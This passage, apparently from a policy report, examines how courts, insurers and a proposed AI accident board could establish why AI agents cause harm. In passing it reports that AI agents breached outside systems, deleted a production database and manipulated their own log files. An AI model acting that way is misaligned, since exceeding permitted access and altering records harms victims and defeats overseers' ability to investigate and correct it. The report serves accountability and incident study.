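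The burden of proof stays with the claimant, but under Article 10 a court must presume a defect or a causal link in certain situations:

- It presumes a defect if the defendant fails to disclose the evidence, if the product breaches a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that harm, or if an obvious malfunction in foreseeable use caused the damage.
- It presumes the causal link if the product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect.
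- It presumes either or both if proof remains excessively difficult despite disclosure, for instance because the technology is complex, and the claimant shows that the defect or the link is likely.

The defendant can rebut each presumption. A developer that withholds evidence could still face a heavier penalty than Tesla, which paid only the recovery costs because Bloom did not find intent, whereas Article 10 does not require intent. American judges can similarly treat disputed facts as proven when a party disobeys a discovery order.

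A presumption lets a court decide a case when evidence is missing, but the cause may stay unknown. If a developer loses because it refused to disclose its training records, nobody learns whether training was at fault. A developer may also struggle to rebut a presumption if the deployer has the evidence, because the deployer is usually not a defendant under the directive. In the heating case, the developer would have to use national procedure to get the supplier's targets and staff messages.

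### Proposed Rule 707

Parties may also want to use an AI system's output as evidence. US Federal Rule of Evidence 702 requires expert testimony to rest on sufficient facts and reliable methods, but a party might offer an AI's conclusions without an expert. The judiciary's Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) points out that "an AI process cannot be cross-examined". Its proposed Rule 707 would apply the standards for experts to such output. The latest draft would normally require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, although a court could accept other proof, such as validation tests, in exceptional circumstances.

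The rule could matter if a company had a model read a million lines of agent logs and offered the model's summary in court. It might also apply to an agent's explanation of its own actions, like the "confession" in the PocketOS case. Such an explanation would probably fail under the rule because no expert could show that the agent reliably reports its own reasons. A plain record of the agent's commands is not an opinion, so the rule would probably not cover it.

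The committee held the proposal back for more study in May 2026. It could not take effect for more than three years, according to Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026). At a hearing in October, experts struggled to separate "AI-generated" conclusions from ordinary uses of software, according to Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026). *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (Overley, 2026) reports that by November, officials were "inching toward mothballing" the judiciary's AI rules. For now, a party can try to introduce an AI's conclusions without an expert under the authentication rules, which set a lower standard than Rule 702.

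### What compulsion buys

OpenAI chose the dates that METR and Redwood could investigate and kept the power to redact their report. In a lawsuit, a judge settles disputes over scope after hearing both sides. Lawyers can also use cross-examination to question claims that a press statement can leave vague. A developer that says a human clerk would have done no better would have to tell the opposing lawyer which tests it had run, and that lawyer's experts may have run others. This questioning partly offsets the bias of hired experts.

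Even so, a determined party can slow disclosure. Law360's *Tesla Faces Case-Ending Sanctions In Fla. Fatal Crash Suit* reports that in another Florida crash case, which concerns underbody impact tests, a family has asked the court for case-ending sanctions because it says Tesla repeatedly refused to hand over records. The *Benavides* verdict came more than six years after the crash, and a developer may have retired its model long before a trial. The snapshot in *Benavides* survived partly because the police had kept the hardware. The hacker says that Tesla has since tightened access to crash data, and that he could not repeat the recovery on a car that crashed today.

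Many incidents never reach court because of the cost. A claim worth tens of millions of dollars can justify paying for experts and years of legal work, but a small firm whose agent deletes a week of bookings would spend more on finding the cause than it had lost.

Settlements often end the inquiry just before the evidence becomes public. Jalopnik reports that Tesla settled at least four more Autopilot suits after the verdict. In September 2026 it settled another, over a California crash in which the driver of a Model S died when the car hit a fire engine, according to IT之家's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026). The terms are confidential. *Garcia* was also settled before any court decided the cause. If the expert reports stay sealed, the next family may have to pay for the same tests. Angulo and Benavides Leon's sister say they refused a confidential offer because they wanted the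 public to know what had happened, and much of what is known about the snapshot depends on that decision.

Even a public verdict settles only a legal question, and jurors normally give no reasons. The 33% figure does not estimate how many such crashes a stricter Autopilot would prevent, and engineers could not use it to work out a fix.

### Lawsuits and candid postmortems

The threat of discovery can also make a company's postmortems less candid. The Raines' amended complaint includes OpenAI's admission that its safety training may degrade in long conversations. A cautious company can have its lawyers direct the investigation and claim legal privilege over much of what they write, although privilege does not cover the underlying facts.

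Under US Federal Rule of Evidence 407, a plaintiff cannot use a later repair to prove that a product was defective, but many courts do not extend that protection to the analysis that led to the repair. A developer therefore takes less legal risk by fixing a fault than by explaining it in public.

It is unknown how much the threat of a lawsuit makes companies less candid. OpenAI published damaging evidence about its own training after the Hugging Face breach, while it was already facing other lawsuits. Researchers could compare the internal postmortems that companies wrote before and after they expected a claim, if companies let them. Removing the threat would also remove the duty to preserve evidence, and a developer with a 30-day retention policy could then lawfully let the logs of an accident expire before anyone had asked to see them.

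## Do insurers have reason to find the true cause?

A firm that can't afford years of discovery may still have insurance. Its insurer can hire experts within days of an incident and can often see records the firm would never publish. But an insurer only needs to know enough to decide whether it must pay and whether it can get the money back from someone else.

### From notice to subrogation

Suppose a cold-storage company uses an AI agent to run its refrigeration and tells it to cut electricity use by 15%. The agent raises the temperature in a warehouse, and $2 million of customers' food spoils. The company owes its customers compensation and has insurance for such claims.

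The company first notifies its insurer of the loss. Policies usually require prompt notice, and a company that delays may also lose access to the developer's logs. An adjuster, who handles the claim for the insurer, works out what happened and what it cost. If the cause is unclear, the adjuster may hire a forensic expert to read the agent's logs, check the sensors and perhaps rerun the agent on the same readings.

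The insurer then decides whether the policy covers the loss. If it does, the insurer pays up to the policy's limit, minus a deductible (the first part of the loss, which the company bears). After paying, the insurer can try to recover the money from whoever caused the loss, a right called subrogation. Here it would pursue the agent's developer.

An adjuster could also miss the agent's role, because a warm warehouse looks like the result of a refrigeration fault. Verisk, which supplies the industry with data and standard policy wording, has warned that insurers may not recognise a cyber event as the cause of physical damage, according to Intelligent Insurer's *AI agents could create an ‘invisible cyber’ challenge for insurers* (2026).

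### Which cause suits which insurer

| Insurer | Cause that suits it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The deployer's, before it accepts the claim | Any cause the policy excludes | It need not pay |
| The deployer's, after it has paid | A defect in the model | It can recover from the developer |
| The developer's | The deployer's targets or settings | The claim against the developer fails |
| An insurer of both firms | Often neither | A recovery moves money between its own policies |

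The deployer's insurer may have to choose between blaming the company and blaming the model. If it refuses the claim because the company deliberately set a reckless target, and a court later orders the insurer to pay, it can hardly then blame the model.

An insurer that covers both firms still has some financial interest in which one is blamed. If the storage company's deductible is $100,000 and the developer's is $1 million, moving the whole loss to the developer saves the insurer $900,000. OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly considered captives, which are insurers owned by the companies they cover. A captive would share its owner's interest in the diagnosis.

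An insurer can gain from one account of the cause, as a dispute over Facebook and Instagram shows. Thousands of lawsuits allege that Meta designed the platforms to be addictive and so harmed children. Hartford, Chubb and more than 20 other insurers argued that they need not pay for Meta's defence, because their policies covered accidents and the suits described deliberate design choices. Meta replied that it had not intended the harm. Insurance Journal's *Meta Loses Insurance for Defense in Major Social Media Addiction Litigation* (2026) reports that a Delaware judge sided with the insurers. He relied only on what the lawsuits alleged, so the insurers won without anyone establishing what had harmed the children. He did not decide whether the insurers must cover any damages.

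The law firm Barnes & Thornburg objects that most courts treat a deliberate act as an accident if its result was unexpected and unintended. Insurers could still try the argument on a deployer's 15% target or a developer's choice of training reward. It would be weaker there than in Meta's case, because a cold-storage company doesn't want the food it stores to get warm, whereas Meta allegedly wanted the engagement that caused the harm.

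### When is it worth suing the developer?

Ignoring the deductible, suppose the storage company's insurer has paid the full $2 million. Suing the developer would cost $300,000, win or lose. The insurer has a 60% chance of proving that a model defect caused the loss, and would then recover as much as the contract allows. Its expected gain from suing is 60% of that recovery, minus $300,000.

| | No cap on the developer's liability | Cap of $500,000 |
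|---|---|---|
| Recovery if the insurer wins | $2,000,000 | $500,000 |
| Expected recovery, at 60% | $1,200,000 | $300,000 |
| Legal costs | $300,000 | $300,000 |
| Expected gain | $900,000 | $0 |
| Chance of winning needed to break even | 15% | 60% |

The cap normally binds the insurer because the insurer takes over its customer's claim, including the contract's limits. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the American think tank CSIS, reports that OpenAI's standard business terms set the cap at what the customer paid in the last twelve months. If the storage company had paid less than $500,000, its insurer would on average lose money by suing.

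If an early replay reliably showed whether the insurer would win, the insurer could avoid spending $300,000 on each of the 40% of cases it would lose. The replay would therefore be worth up to $120,000 per case, with or without the cap. This gives the insurer reason to pay for a cheap test even when suing without one is worth nothing. But the insurer would need the same version of the model, and a developer protected by a cap has little reason to provide it before a lawsuit.

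Insurers also miss chances to recover money. PYMNTS's *Insurance Claims Lose the Paper Chase as AI Gets to Work* reports that a Swiss Re tool found hundreds of recovery opportunities that human adjusters had overlooked.

### AI exclusions in late 2026

Insurers can avoid much of the work of finding the true cause by excluding AI from their policies. AIG, Great American and WR Berkley asked US regulators for permission to do this, according to The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies*. CSIS counts more than 60 insurers that filed for AI exclusions in 2026.

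Published approval rates differ widely. CSIS cites a report in The Information that state regulators had approved more than 80% of requests from subsidiaries of large insurers. Insuraviews, a company that tracks filings, put approvals at just over 41% and outright rejections below 1%, according to *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026* from Big “I”, an association of insurance agents. Many of the remaining filings may have been awaiting a decision, in which case both figures suggest that regulators rarely refuse.

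Many insurers copy wording from Verisk, which issued three standard exclusions in January 2026. Big “I”'s *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* describes them:

- CG 40 47 removes injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury" such as defamation from general liability policies when they arise from generative AI.
- CG 40 48 removes only personal and advertising injury.
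- CG 35 08 removes injury and property damage from policies that cover products and completed work.

The forms define generative AI as a trained system that can create content or responses, including text and code. That definition probably covers most agents built on language models. Even so, Verisk confirmed in July that it was drafting separate exclusions for agents, according to CSIS.

Some approved exclusions may go unused. AIG has said it has no current plans to use its own. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) reported that, as of July 2026, one of the people who wrote Verisk's forms did not know how many insurers had adopted them. In November, Lucas's *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (2026) reported that exclusions were spreading through general liability policies and errors and omissions policies (which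 cover professional mistakes). According to Hinton's *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don’t Know They’ve Lost Cover* (2026), Erin Kenneally, whose company wants to sell insurers evidence for pricing AI risk, says insurers are excluding AI from policies faster than they are adding cover for it. Neither claim comes with a public count of policies in force.

A broad exclusion gives an insurer little reason to find out why an agent misbehaved. The CG 40 47 exclusion applies to harm "arising out of, or attributable to" generative AI, according to National Law Review's *The New AI Coverage Fight*. In the warehouse case, the agent would be involved whether the cause was a model defect, the 15% target or careless permissions, so the insurer could refuse to pay without determining which it was. Berkley's exclusion is broader and applies to "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a claimant's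 allegation might be enough to trigger it.

Such exclusions also give the deployer a reason to leave the AI out of its account of the loss. The storage company might tell its insurer that a technician set the wrong temperature but tell the developer that the model did, so the developer's lawyers would want to compare the two accounts.

Some cyber policies now expressly cover AI, but they often assume somebody broke in. Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* points out that the PocketOS agent used a valid token, so there may have been no insured event. Even a policy that covers AI may cap those claims well below its main limit, for example at $500,000 in a $5 million programme.

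No paid or disputed insurance claim over an AI agent's actions appears to be public. In July, a lawyer who works on insurance disputes told Insurance Journal that there was still no leading case on how courts will read the AI exclusions. But Rosanes's *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* cites a Gallagher survey in which one in five insurance professionals said their clients had suffered losses linked to AI. Insurers may have paid for some of these losses under ordinary policies without calling them AI claims.

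### What specialist insurers test

A few insurers sell cover specifically for AI. Munich Re offers aiSure to both vendors and deployers. According to CSIS, the insurer and the customer agree on a measure such as an error rate, and the policy pays if the system does worse. If they agreed on an error rate of 2% and the actual rate reached 5%, the policy would pay without anyone having to decide whether the model or the customer's settings were responsible. That should make payment quicker, but it leaves the cause unexplained.

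Armilla tests models for weaknesses before it insures them and checks how the customer manages risk (Newsmax, *Who Covers AI Business Blunders?*, 2026). It refuses to cover uses such as medical diagnosis. Its chief executive says it doesn't need years of claims data to estimate the chance that a model will fail (Thaler, *Insurtech Armilla says it can underwrite AI exposure*, 2025). The mistakes Armilla lists as covered include agents' wrong decisions and failures to escalate a problem. CSIS puts Armilla's limit at $25 million per customer.

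The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) certifies agents and insures them for up to $50 million. It has its own standard, AIUC-1, which its co-founder compares to a well-known security certificate, according to Fortune (2025).

Test results from before an incident could be very useful evidence. If the warehouse agent behaved well in March and badly in July, an investigator could look for what changed in between. But an insurer that passed the agent in March has some reason not to find that the fault already existed then.

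Testudo insures companies that use AI from outside vendors and promises not to burden them with invasive audits. Harbor, a start-up that raised $10 million in October, plans to monitor every agent a customer runs, block bad actions and insure the remaining risk, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026). Its monitoring could produce a log that neither the developer nor the deployer controls. But if Harbor's own filter let a harmful command through, Harbor would also have a stake in what was found to be the cause.

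### Steam boilers and cyber attacks

Insurers have built technical expertise before. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded in 1866, sent engineers to examine the boilers it insured. CSIS describes similar work on fires and cars. Fire insurers founded the National Fire Protection Association in 1896, and state and local governments turned its model codes into law. Car insurers funded the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, whose crash-test ratings have influenced car design for decades.

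A boiler insurer saved money whenever its inspector found a dangerous boiler before it exploded. The inspector could look at the metal, and the owner could hardly swap the boiler overnight without anyone noticing, whereas a developer can swap a model that way.

Cyber insurance is a less encouraging precedent. CSIS cites work by Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who found that cyber insurers competed on price and breadth of cover, set shallow security requirements and enforced them inconsistently. The insurers also paid ransoms, which arguably financed more attacks. CSIS adds that they never acquired tools to inspect their customers' security or pooled incident data systematically. The market still grew to several billion dollars a year in US premiums, so insurers can build a business on a risk they investigate poorly.

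AI insurance currently looks more like cyber insurance. In a 2025 survey by the Lloyd's Market Association, which CSIS quotes, respondents said insurers are "remote to insureds' use of AI". IAPP's *How AI liability risks are challenging the insurance landscape* quotes an insurance specialist who could not confirm that AI governance was yet a standard criterion for granting cover. Yet an AI agent can leave better evidence than an exploded boiler, because an expert may be able to rerun the agent.

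### Would insurers share what they learn?

The best argument that insurers would improve diagnosis is that they see many customers. If 500 of them use the same model and one suffers a loss, the insurer needs to know whether the other 499 are at risk. It can also compare failures across customers. Similar failures at 30 firms with different targets would point towards the model, and no single deployer could discover that pattern from its own records.

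*Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a July 2026 report by AIUC and researchers from Anthropic, OpenAI and other organisations, proposes that insurers build shared standards, incident data, monitoring and claims handling for agents. AIUC would gain from a larger market for its products, but the proposal would address the weaknesses that CSIS found in cyber insurance.

An insurer that spots such a pattern might well keep it to itself so that it can price the risk better than its rivals. Publishing the cause of an incident could also help people suing the insurer's own customer, whose defence the insurer may be paying for. When an insurer settles with a developer, both may want confidentiality.

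The report draws partly on the example of the Closed Claims Project, in which American anaesthetists study insurers' files on closed malpractice claims and publish the patterns without naming anyone. An insurer has much less to lose by sharing its files once a case is over. By the time an AI claim closed, the developer might have retired the model, but findings about mistakes in setting permissions and targets would still be useful because companies can repeat them with any model.

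## Could an accident board on the aviation model investigate AI incidents?

Insurers can keep what they learn to themselves, and lawsuits often end in confidential settlements. The NTSB, which investigated the Tempe and BlueCruise crashes, publishes its findings and has no stake in who pays for an accident. Members of Congress from both parties now want a similar board for AI incidents. But the NTSB relies heavily on companies that do have a stake in its conclusions, and an AI board would probably have to do the same.

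### How the party system works

The NTSB handles about 2,500 accidents and incidents a year with about 400 employees, according to the NTSB's *The Party System*. It therefore brings in outside organisations as "parties" to an investigation to supply expertise it lacks. After an airliner crash, the parties might include the airline, the manufacturers of the aircraft and its engines, and the pilots' union.

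The rules on who can be a party to a National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigation are in Part 831 of Title 49 of the Code of Federal Regulations, in a section reproduced by FindLaw. A party's employees, functions, activities or products must have played a part in the accident, and it must be able to send qualified technical staff. Where practicable, those staff should not have been directly involved in the accident. Only the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has a right to take part in an aviation case. Under NTSB guidance, the board chooses the other parties, and nobody can appeal its choice.

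A party's representative may not hold a legal position or represent claimants or insurers. This rule keeps the investigation technical, but it also lets a manufacturer that expects a lawsuit send engineers to examine the wreckage, while the families who may sue it cannot send experts of their own.

Parties to an NTSB investigation see the facts they help collect, and the NTSB may show them another party's confidential information. In return, a party that reviews its own procedures because of the accident must give the findings to the NTSB. Parties may not release information about the investigation to the public without the NTSB's approval.

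The parties' direct role ends with fact-finding. They may submit proposed findings, but under the agency's party form, NTSB staff do the analysis independently. Staff then draft the report, and the five board members vote on the probable cause and any changes to the draft, according to NTSB (2024) guidance.

Under federal law, nobody may use any part of the board's report in a civil suit for damages. The ban encourages witnesses to be candid and stops jurors from treating a government finding as a verdict. It doesn't cover the investigators' factual reports, which set out material such as recorder data without naming a cause. Claimants can use those reports and hire their own experts to interpret them.

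### When parties hold back evidence or talk to the press

Trans World Airlines Flight 800 exploded off New York in July 1996, killing all 230 people on board. Four years later, the NTSB concluded that vapour in the centre fuel tank had exploded, most likely because of a short circuit. Air-conditioning equipment beneath the tank had heated it. Boeing, a party to the investigation, had studied overheating in the same tank of a military 747 in 1980, but the board did not receive the study until 1999, after it had run its own flight tests on tank temperatures. Boeing denied withholding the study deliberately, which may well be true, since its civil and military divisions were separate. Even so, the board had depended on Boeing to identify the relevant files.

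The research institute RAND reviewed the party system at the NTSB's request and found, in a report published in 2000, that it worked well enough in most cases. But Featherston and Sterman's *Fly By* reports RAND's warning that conflicts of interest could undermine an investigation or make people doubt it. The risk of civil litigation was one source of these conflicts. RAND recommended keeping the parties but adding independent experts, for example from NASA and universities, and strengthening the NTSB's own staff. It also called for a fuller account of causes instead of a terse statement of probable cause.

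The board has reacted more visibly to parties that comment publicly before an investigation ends. In March 2018 a Tesla on Autopilot hit a highway barrier in Mountain View, California, and the driver died. During the investigation, Tesla published data from the car and blamed the driver's inattention. In April the NTSB removed Tesla as a party. Tesla replied that it had already withdrawn, because the agreement stopped it from releasing information about Autopilot to the public. The board later blamed both Autopilot's steering and the distracted driver, so Tesla's account had again been incomplete.

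Boeing got a lighter penalty in June 2024, after one of its executives briefed reporters on the panel that blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 that January and discussed possible causes. The NTSB accused Boeing of blatantly violating the rules. It let the company remain a party but cut off its access to the information investigators were gathering and barred it from questioning other participants at the public hearing. The board also objected that Boeing had portrayed the inquiry as a search for the individual responsible for the work.

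If the Kiro outage had come before such a board, Amazon would have needed permission to announce "user error" the day after the news report. That would have left the public with only the employees' version for a while, so an AI board would need to publish basic facts quickly, as the NTSB does in its preliminary reports.

The NTSB's main penalty, loss of access to information, hurts a party only if it needs information that others hold. Tesla already had most of the data from its own car. A developer that holds the model's weights, training records and reasoning would also lose little by leaving an investigation, but a small deployer could lose its only chance to see that evidence. An AI board therefore needs the power to compel evidence from companies that do not want to be parties.

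### Two bills in Congress

Senator Ed Markey, a Democrat, introduced the Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations Act on 24 September 2026 (Johnson 2026, *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks*; ExecutiveGov). On 18 November, Representative Morgan Luttrell, a Republican, introduced the ROOT CAUSE Act with Democrat Ritchie Torres as a co-sponsor (Infosecurity Magazine; ExecutiveGov, *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*).

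| | NTSB | Markey's bill | ROOT CAUSE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position in government | Independent agency | Independent, coordinating with the commerce secretary | Inside the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) |
| Members | Five, whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms | The same, with at most three from one party | Rules on membership and conflicts of interest |
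| Subpoenas | Yes | Yes | None in press accounts of the bill |
| Scope | All civil aviation accidents, and some in other transport | Major cyber incidents, near misses and failures of oversight | Major cyber incidents, including AI-linked attacks, if a majority votes to investigate |
| Liability | Assigns none, and nobody may use its report in damages suits | Assigns none | Assigns none |
| Publication | Public reports and evidence files | Public findings and recommendations | Published selection criteria, with rules to protect sensitive material |

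Neither bill appears to have become law by December 2026, and both will lapse unless this Congress passes them before it ends in early January. Johnson (2026), in *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation*, reports that House Democrats plan to investigate AI companies and push for new rules, so similar bills could return.

Markey's bill is closer to the NTSB model and would probably produce more trustworthy findings. The House version has no reported subpoena power and would put the board inside CISA, which the board might need to criticise. Another bill in the same package would have CISA help federal agencies secure their AI agents. If one of those agents caused an incident, the board would have to examine CISA's advice. Congress moved the NTSB out of the Department of Transportation in 1974 to avoid this problem.

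The United States has already tried a board of the House type. The Cyber Safety Review Board began work in 2022 under the Department of Homeland Security, with members from government and industry and no subpoena power. In 2024 it reported that Microsoft had publicly named a likely cause for a Chinese intrusion, admitted to the board that the explanation was inaccurate, and then left it uncorrected for months. So a board without subpoena power can correct a company's explanation of an incident if the company cooperates. At a Senate hearing in January 2024, Trey Herr of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, argued for subpoenas where companies have a profit motive to protect information, according to The Washington Times (2024).

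The department dismissed the whole board in January 2025, while the board was investigating Chinese hacking of American phone companies. A five-year term may offer only limited protection against dismissal, since President Trump removed an NTSB member, Alvin Brown, in May 2025.

Finding independent board members is also difficult, because most people who understand frontier models have worked for a developer. A draft law from DHS (2023) would have barred the review board's outside members from cases in which their employers had a financial interest. That rule would be worth copying, though it wouldn't cover a member who hopes to work for the company under investigation.

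The industry has its own scheme, the Shared AI Findings Exchange of August 2026. A private exchange may be able to pass on a warning faster than a public board can hold a vote. But it cannot subpoena anyone, and a company that expects a lawsuit will be careful about what it contributes.

Both boards would miss most disputes between developers and deployers. The complaints desk, the hotel's rankings and the PocketOS deletion were not major cyber attacks, and Markey's bill gives priority to federal systems and critical infrastructure. How a bill defines its scope matters even for hacking. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), a separate bill that would make companies report incidents to the government exempts incidents in structured testing. The Hugging Face breach, which prompted that bill, began in a structured test.

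### No-fault findings beside liability

An AI accident board would need a law that keeps its reports out of court, like the one that covers the NTSB. A promise not to assign liability would not be enough by itself. Without such a law, the developer and the deployer would fight over the wording of a draft report that could decide a $10 million claim.

MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* reports that under the AI Agent Accountability Act, introduced by Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy, developers could face criminal and civil liability if they lacked reasonable safeguards and "knew, or had reason to know" that an agent could hack. If the bill passed, an engineer who told an accident board that the company had already seen the behaviour in tests might be giving prosecutors evidence. *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After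 ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) reports that at a Senate hearing on 30 September, Hawley pressed for liability while METR's president, Chris Painter, asked for more public information about incidents.

It is hard for one institution both to learn from incidents and to hold people accountable for them. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) reviewed incident reporting in nine safety-critical industries and found that systems meant for both purposes are rare, because people who fear punishment report less. In aviation, the NTSB looks for causes, the FAA enforces its rules and courts award damages. Congress could therefore pass a liability law and also create an AI accident board, provided that it protected what people told the board.

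### Who would be a party after an AI incident?

In the PocketOS case, the natural parties would be PocketOS, Cursor, Anthropic and Railway, since the work or product of each was involved. Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, was directly involved, so the company would ideally send somebody else, which would be hard for a small firm. PocketOS's insurer and the car rental companies' lawyers could not take part. Railway would have to hand over any internal review of the deletion, in addition to its blog post. Cursor and Anthropic, which said nothing in public, could stay silent there but would have to answer the investigators.

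The arrangement works best when the parties have opposing interests. Railway's engineers would scrutinise Cursor's safeguards, and Cursor's would scrutinise Railway's token. The Hugging Face breach would be more awkward, because OpenAI both developed the agents and ran the test. Hugging Face, the victim, could act as a check on OpenAI, but it knew nothing about how OpenAI had trained the agents. METR would not fit the definition of a party, since its work played no part in the breach, so the board would have to hire METR's staff as independent experts, much as RAND recommended.

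Foreign victims would have no guaranteed role in an American board's investigation. Under an international convention, the country where an aircraft crashes normally leads the investigation, and the country that designed or built it may send a representative. AI has no such convention. OpenAI's agents breached an Australian government statistics portal in June 2026, and the company found out in August. Australia's prime minister said OpenAI told his government on 10 September, by sending its findings to a general email inbox, according to Johnson's article on Markey's bill. An American board investigating the breach could invite Australia to take part but would not have to.

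### What is the flight recorder?

An airliner carries a flight data recorder and a cockpit voice recorder, and regulators specify what each must capture. Aircraft operators must preserve the wreckage and records until investigators take charge of them. Each of these has a rough counterpart in an AI incident.

| Aviation evidence | AI counterpart | Who would have to preserve it |
|---|---|---|
| Flight data recorder | Activity log | Integrator and deployer |
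| Cockpit voice recorder | Reasoning before the act | Developer or integrator |
| Wreckage | Exact model version, with its system prompt and safety classifiers | Developer and integrator |
| Maintenance records | Changes to the model, prompts and permissions | Each firm, for what it changed |
| Airline schedules and training records | Targets, staffing and staff messages | Deployer |

Requiring only the operator to preserve evidence, as in aviation, would fail here because a deployer usually has no copy of the model's weights. The developer would have to keep them, starting when any of the firms learned of a serious incident. If the developer had deposited a cryptographic hash of the weights before the incident (a short code that changes if anything in the file changes), outsiders could later check that the preserved version was the same one. They could learn nothing useful about the weights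 from the hash.

AI agents may also be able to alter their own records. ExecutiveGov's *Bipartisan Lawmakers Press House Leaders on AI Risks* describes a letter in which ten House members pointed out that OpenAI's agents had manipulated log files. A trustworthy recorder would therefore have to be outside the agent's reach, for example on a server that allows entries to be added but not changed. The cloud host's records would give investigators a second record of many actions.

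Aviation recorders are less reliable than the comparison implies. The cockpit recorder on the Alaska Airlines 737 kept only two hours of sound, and nobody stopped it before it recorded over the blowout. Boeing no longer had its factory video of the work on the panel, because it kept such video for only about 30 days. Anthropic's default retention period for chat logs in 2025 was also 30 days. The factory work in September caused an accident in January, and a change to an AI system's permissions or target could take just as long to cause an incident.

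### Too many incidents for one board

Companies may soon run so many agents that no board could investigate every harmful mistake. The NTSB is already selective about where it sends staff. Featherston and Sterman found that from 2015 to 2023 it initially planned to send its own staff to only about 14% of aviation cases each year, and that it did not travel to at least 22% of fatal ones. One factor it considers is the likelihood of media attention. An AI board that chose cases the same way would learn little about ordinary failures because it would study the famous ones.

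An accident board could investigate a few major incidents fully and examine a random sample of the rest. Suppose companies reported 20,000 smaller incidents in a year and the board examined 200 of them at random. If it found that training had contributed to 40 of those, the share among all 20,000 would probably lie between 15% and 26%. The sample would miss incidents that nobody noticed or reported.

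Markey's bill would also create a voluntary, anonymised system for reporting near misses. Wei and Heim regard aviation's version as the gold standard. NASA runs the aviation system instead of the FAA, so pilots can report mistakes without writing to the agency that could punish them. The ROOT CAUSE Act's requirement for a majority vote could hinder this kind of routine learning if members had to vote on every small case.

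### Expertise, secrets and standards

A developer's own staff know its training methods better than any outsider, so the board might repeat the TWA 800 problem without noticing. Subpoenas help only if investigators know what to ask for. The best reply is that outsiders with good access can learn quickly. METR and Redwood spent six days at OpenAI and came away with a different account of the agents' motive. A permanent staff that had examined twenty such incidents would ask even better questions, and would not need an invitation to return.

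Confidential information is harder to protect under the party system than in an ordinary inspection. Cursor makes a coding tool that competes with Anthropic's Claude Code, so a party could learn a rival's methods during the investigation. Existing rules let the NTSB decide whether to share a party's confidential information with the others, and an AI board could show reward designs and safety classifiers only to its own staff. The other parties could then check less of the board's reasoning. The board could treat private conversations as the NTSB treats cockpit recordings, which it may not release, though it can publish the relevant parts of a transcript.

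AI also lacks an agreed technical standard. A crash investigator can compare an aircraft with its FAA-certified design, but no approved design exists for judging whether a language model's behaviour is a fault. However, American officials began investigating air accidents in the 1920s, when aviation standards were rudimentary, and their findings helped to improve those standards. An AI board could start by comparing an agent's behaviour with its documentation and with how other models and people handle the same task.

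### When the cause is mainly a target

An accident board can examine incentives as well as machines, as the NTSB did when it criticised Uber's safety culture after the Tempe crash. In the complaints case, a board would need the supplier's bonus rules and any staff warnings about the 95% target. The supplier has strong reason not to volunteer these, and its engineers may never have seen them.

In aviation, a pilots' union can tell investigators about pressure on crews that an airline might not mention. The clerks at the energy supplier, or their union, could give similar evidence if the board counted their work as involved in the incident. They would also have an interest in blaming the target rather than their own supervision of the agent. The developer would support them on that point, and the supplier could contradict them both.

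A finding about incentives might also have no obvious recipient. The NTSB cannot enforce its recommendations, but the FAA can turn them into rules that every airline must follow. No single American agency sets rules for the targets that firms in every industry give their AI agents. Publishing the finding could still help other deployers, and buyers could ask a vendor whether its agent had passed the same test.

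An aviation board's short statement of probable cause would suit AI incidents poorly. If the harm required both a broad permission and a reckless agent, naming only one as the cause would help the firm responsible for the other deny blame. An AI board could instead list every contributing cause with the evidence for it, including how often the act recurred in replays with only that cause removed.

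## Who should run the diagnostic tests, and with what access and independence?

No AI accident board exists yet, so after most incidents the developer or the deployer will choose and pay whoever tests the agent. Researchers have measured how much findings depend on who pays in courtrooms, pollution audits and drug trials, where the data are much better than for AI.

### Does the paymaster change the finding?

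Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013), in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to review the same four offender files. They led some to believe they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence. The experts had trained at a two-day workshop, met a real attorney and thought the job was genuine, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them*.

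Experts who thought the prosecution had hired them tended to give higher risk scores on two standard instruments than experts who thought the defence had. The largest gap between the two groups was 0.85 standard deviations. With a gap that size, if scores follow a bell curve, a random prosecution expert would rate the same offender as riskier than a random defence expert would about 73% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no gap. Not every expert favoured the side they thought had hired them.

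An AI consultant who reads an agent's reasoning for signs of deception uses much the same kind of judgement, so a similar bias is likely. Counting how often an agent deletes a database is less open to that bias.

Real litigants can also pick experts who already agree with them. *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?* (Neal, 2016) surveyed 206 forensic psychologists about death penalty cases. Eighteen would work for the defence but not the prosecution, and on average they opposed the death penalty more strongly than the 140 who would work for anyone. None would work for the prosecution but not the defence. Similarly, researchers who worry about misalignment may prefer to work for safety non-profits, while those who think the worry is exaggerated may prefer to consult for developers. *Improving Criminal Responsibility Determinations Using Structured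 Professional Judgment* reports that forensic experts see more bias in their colleagues than in themselves, so a promise to be impartial offers little protection.

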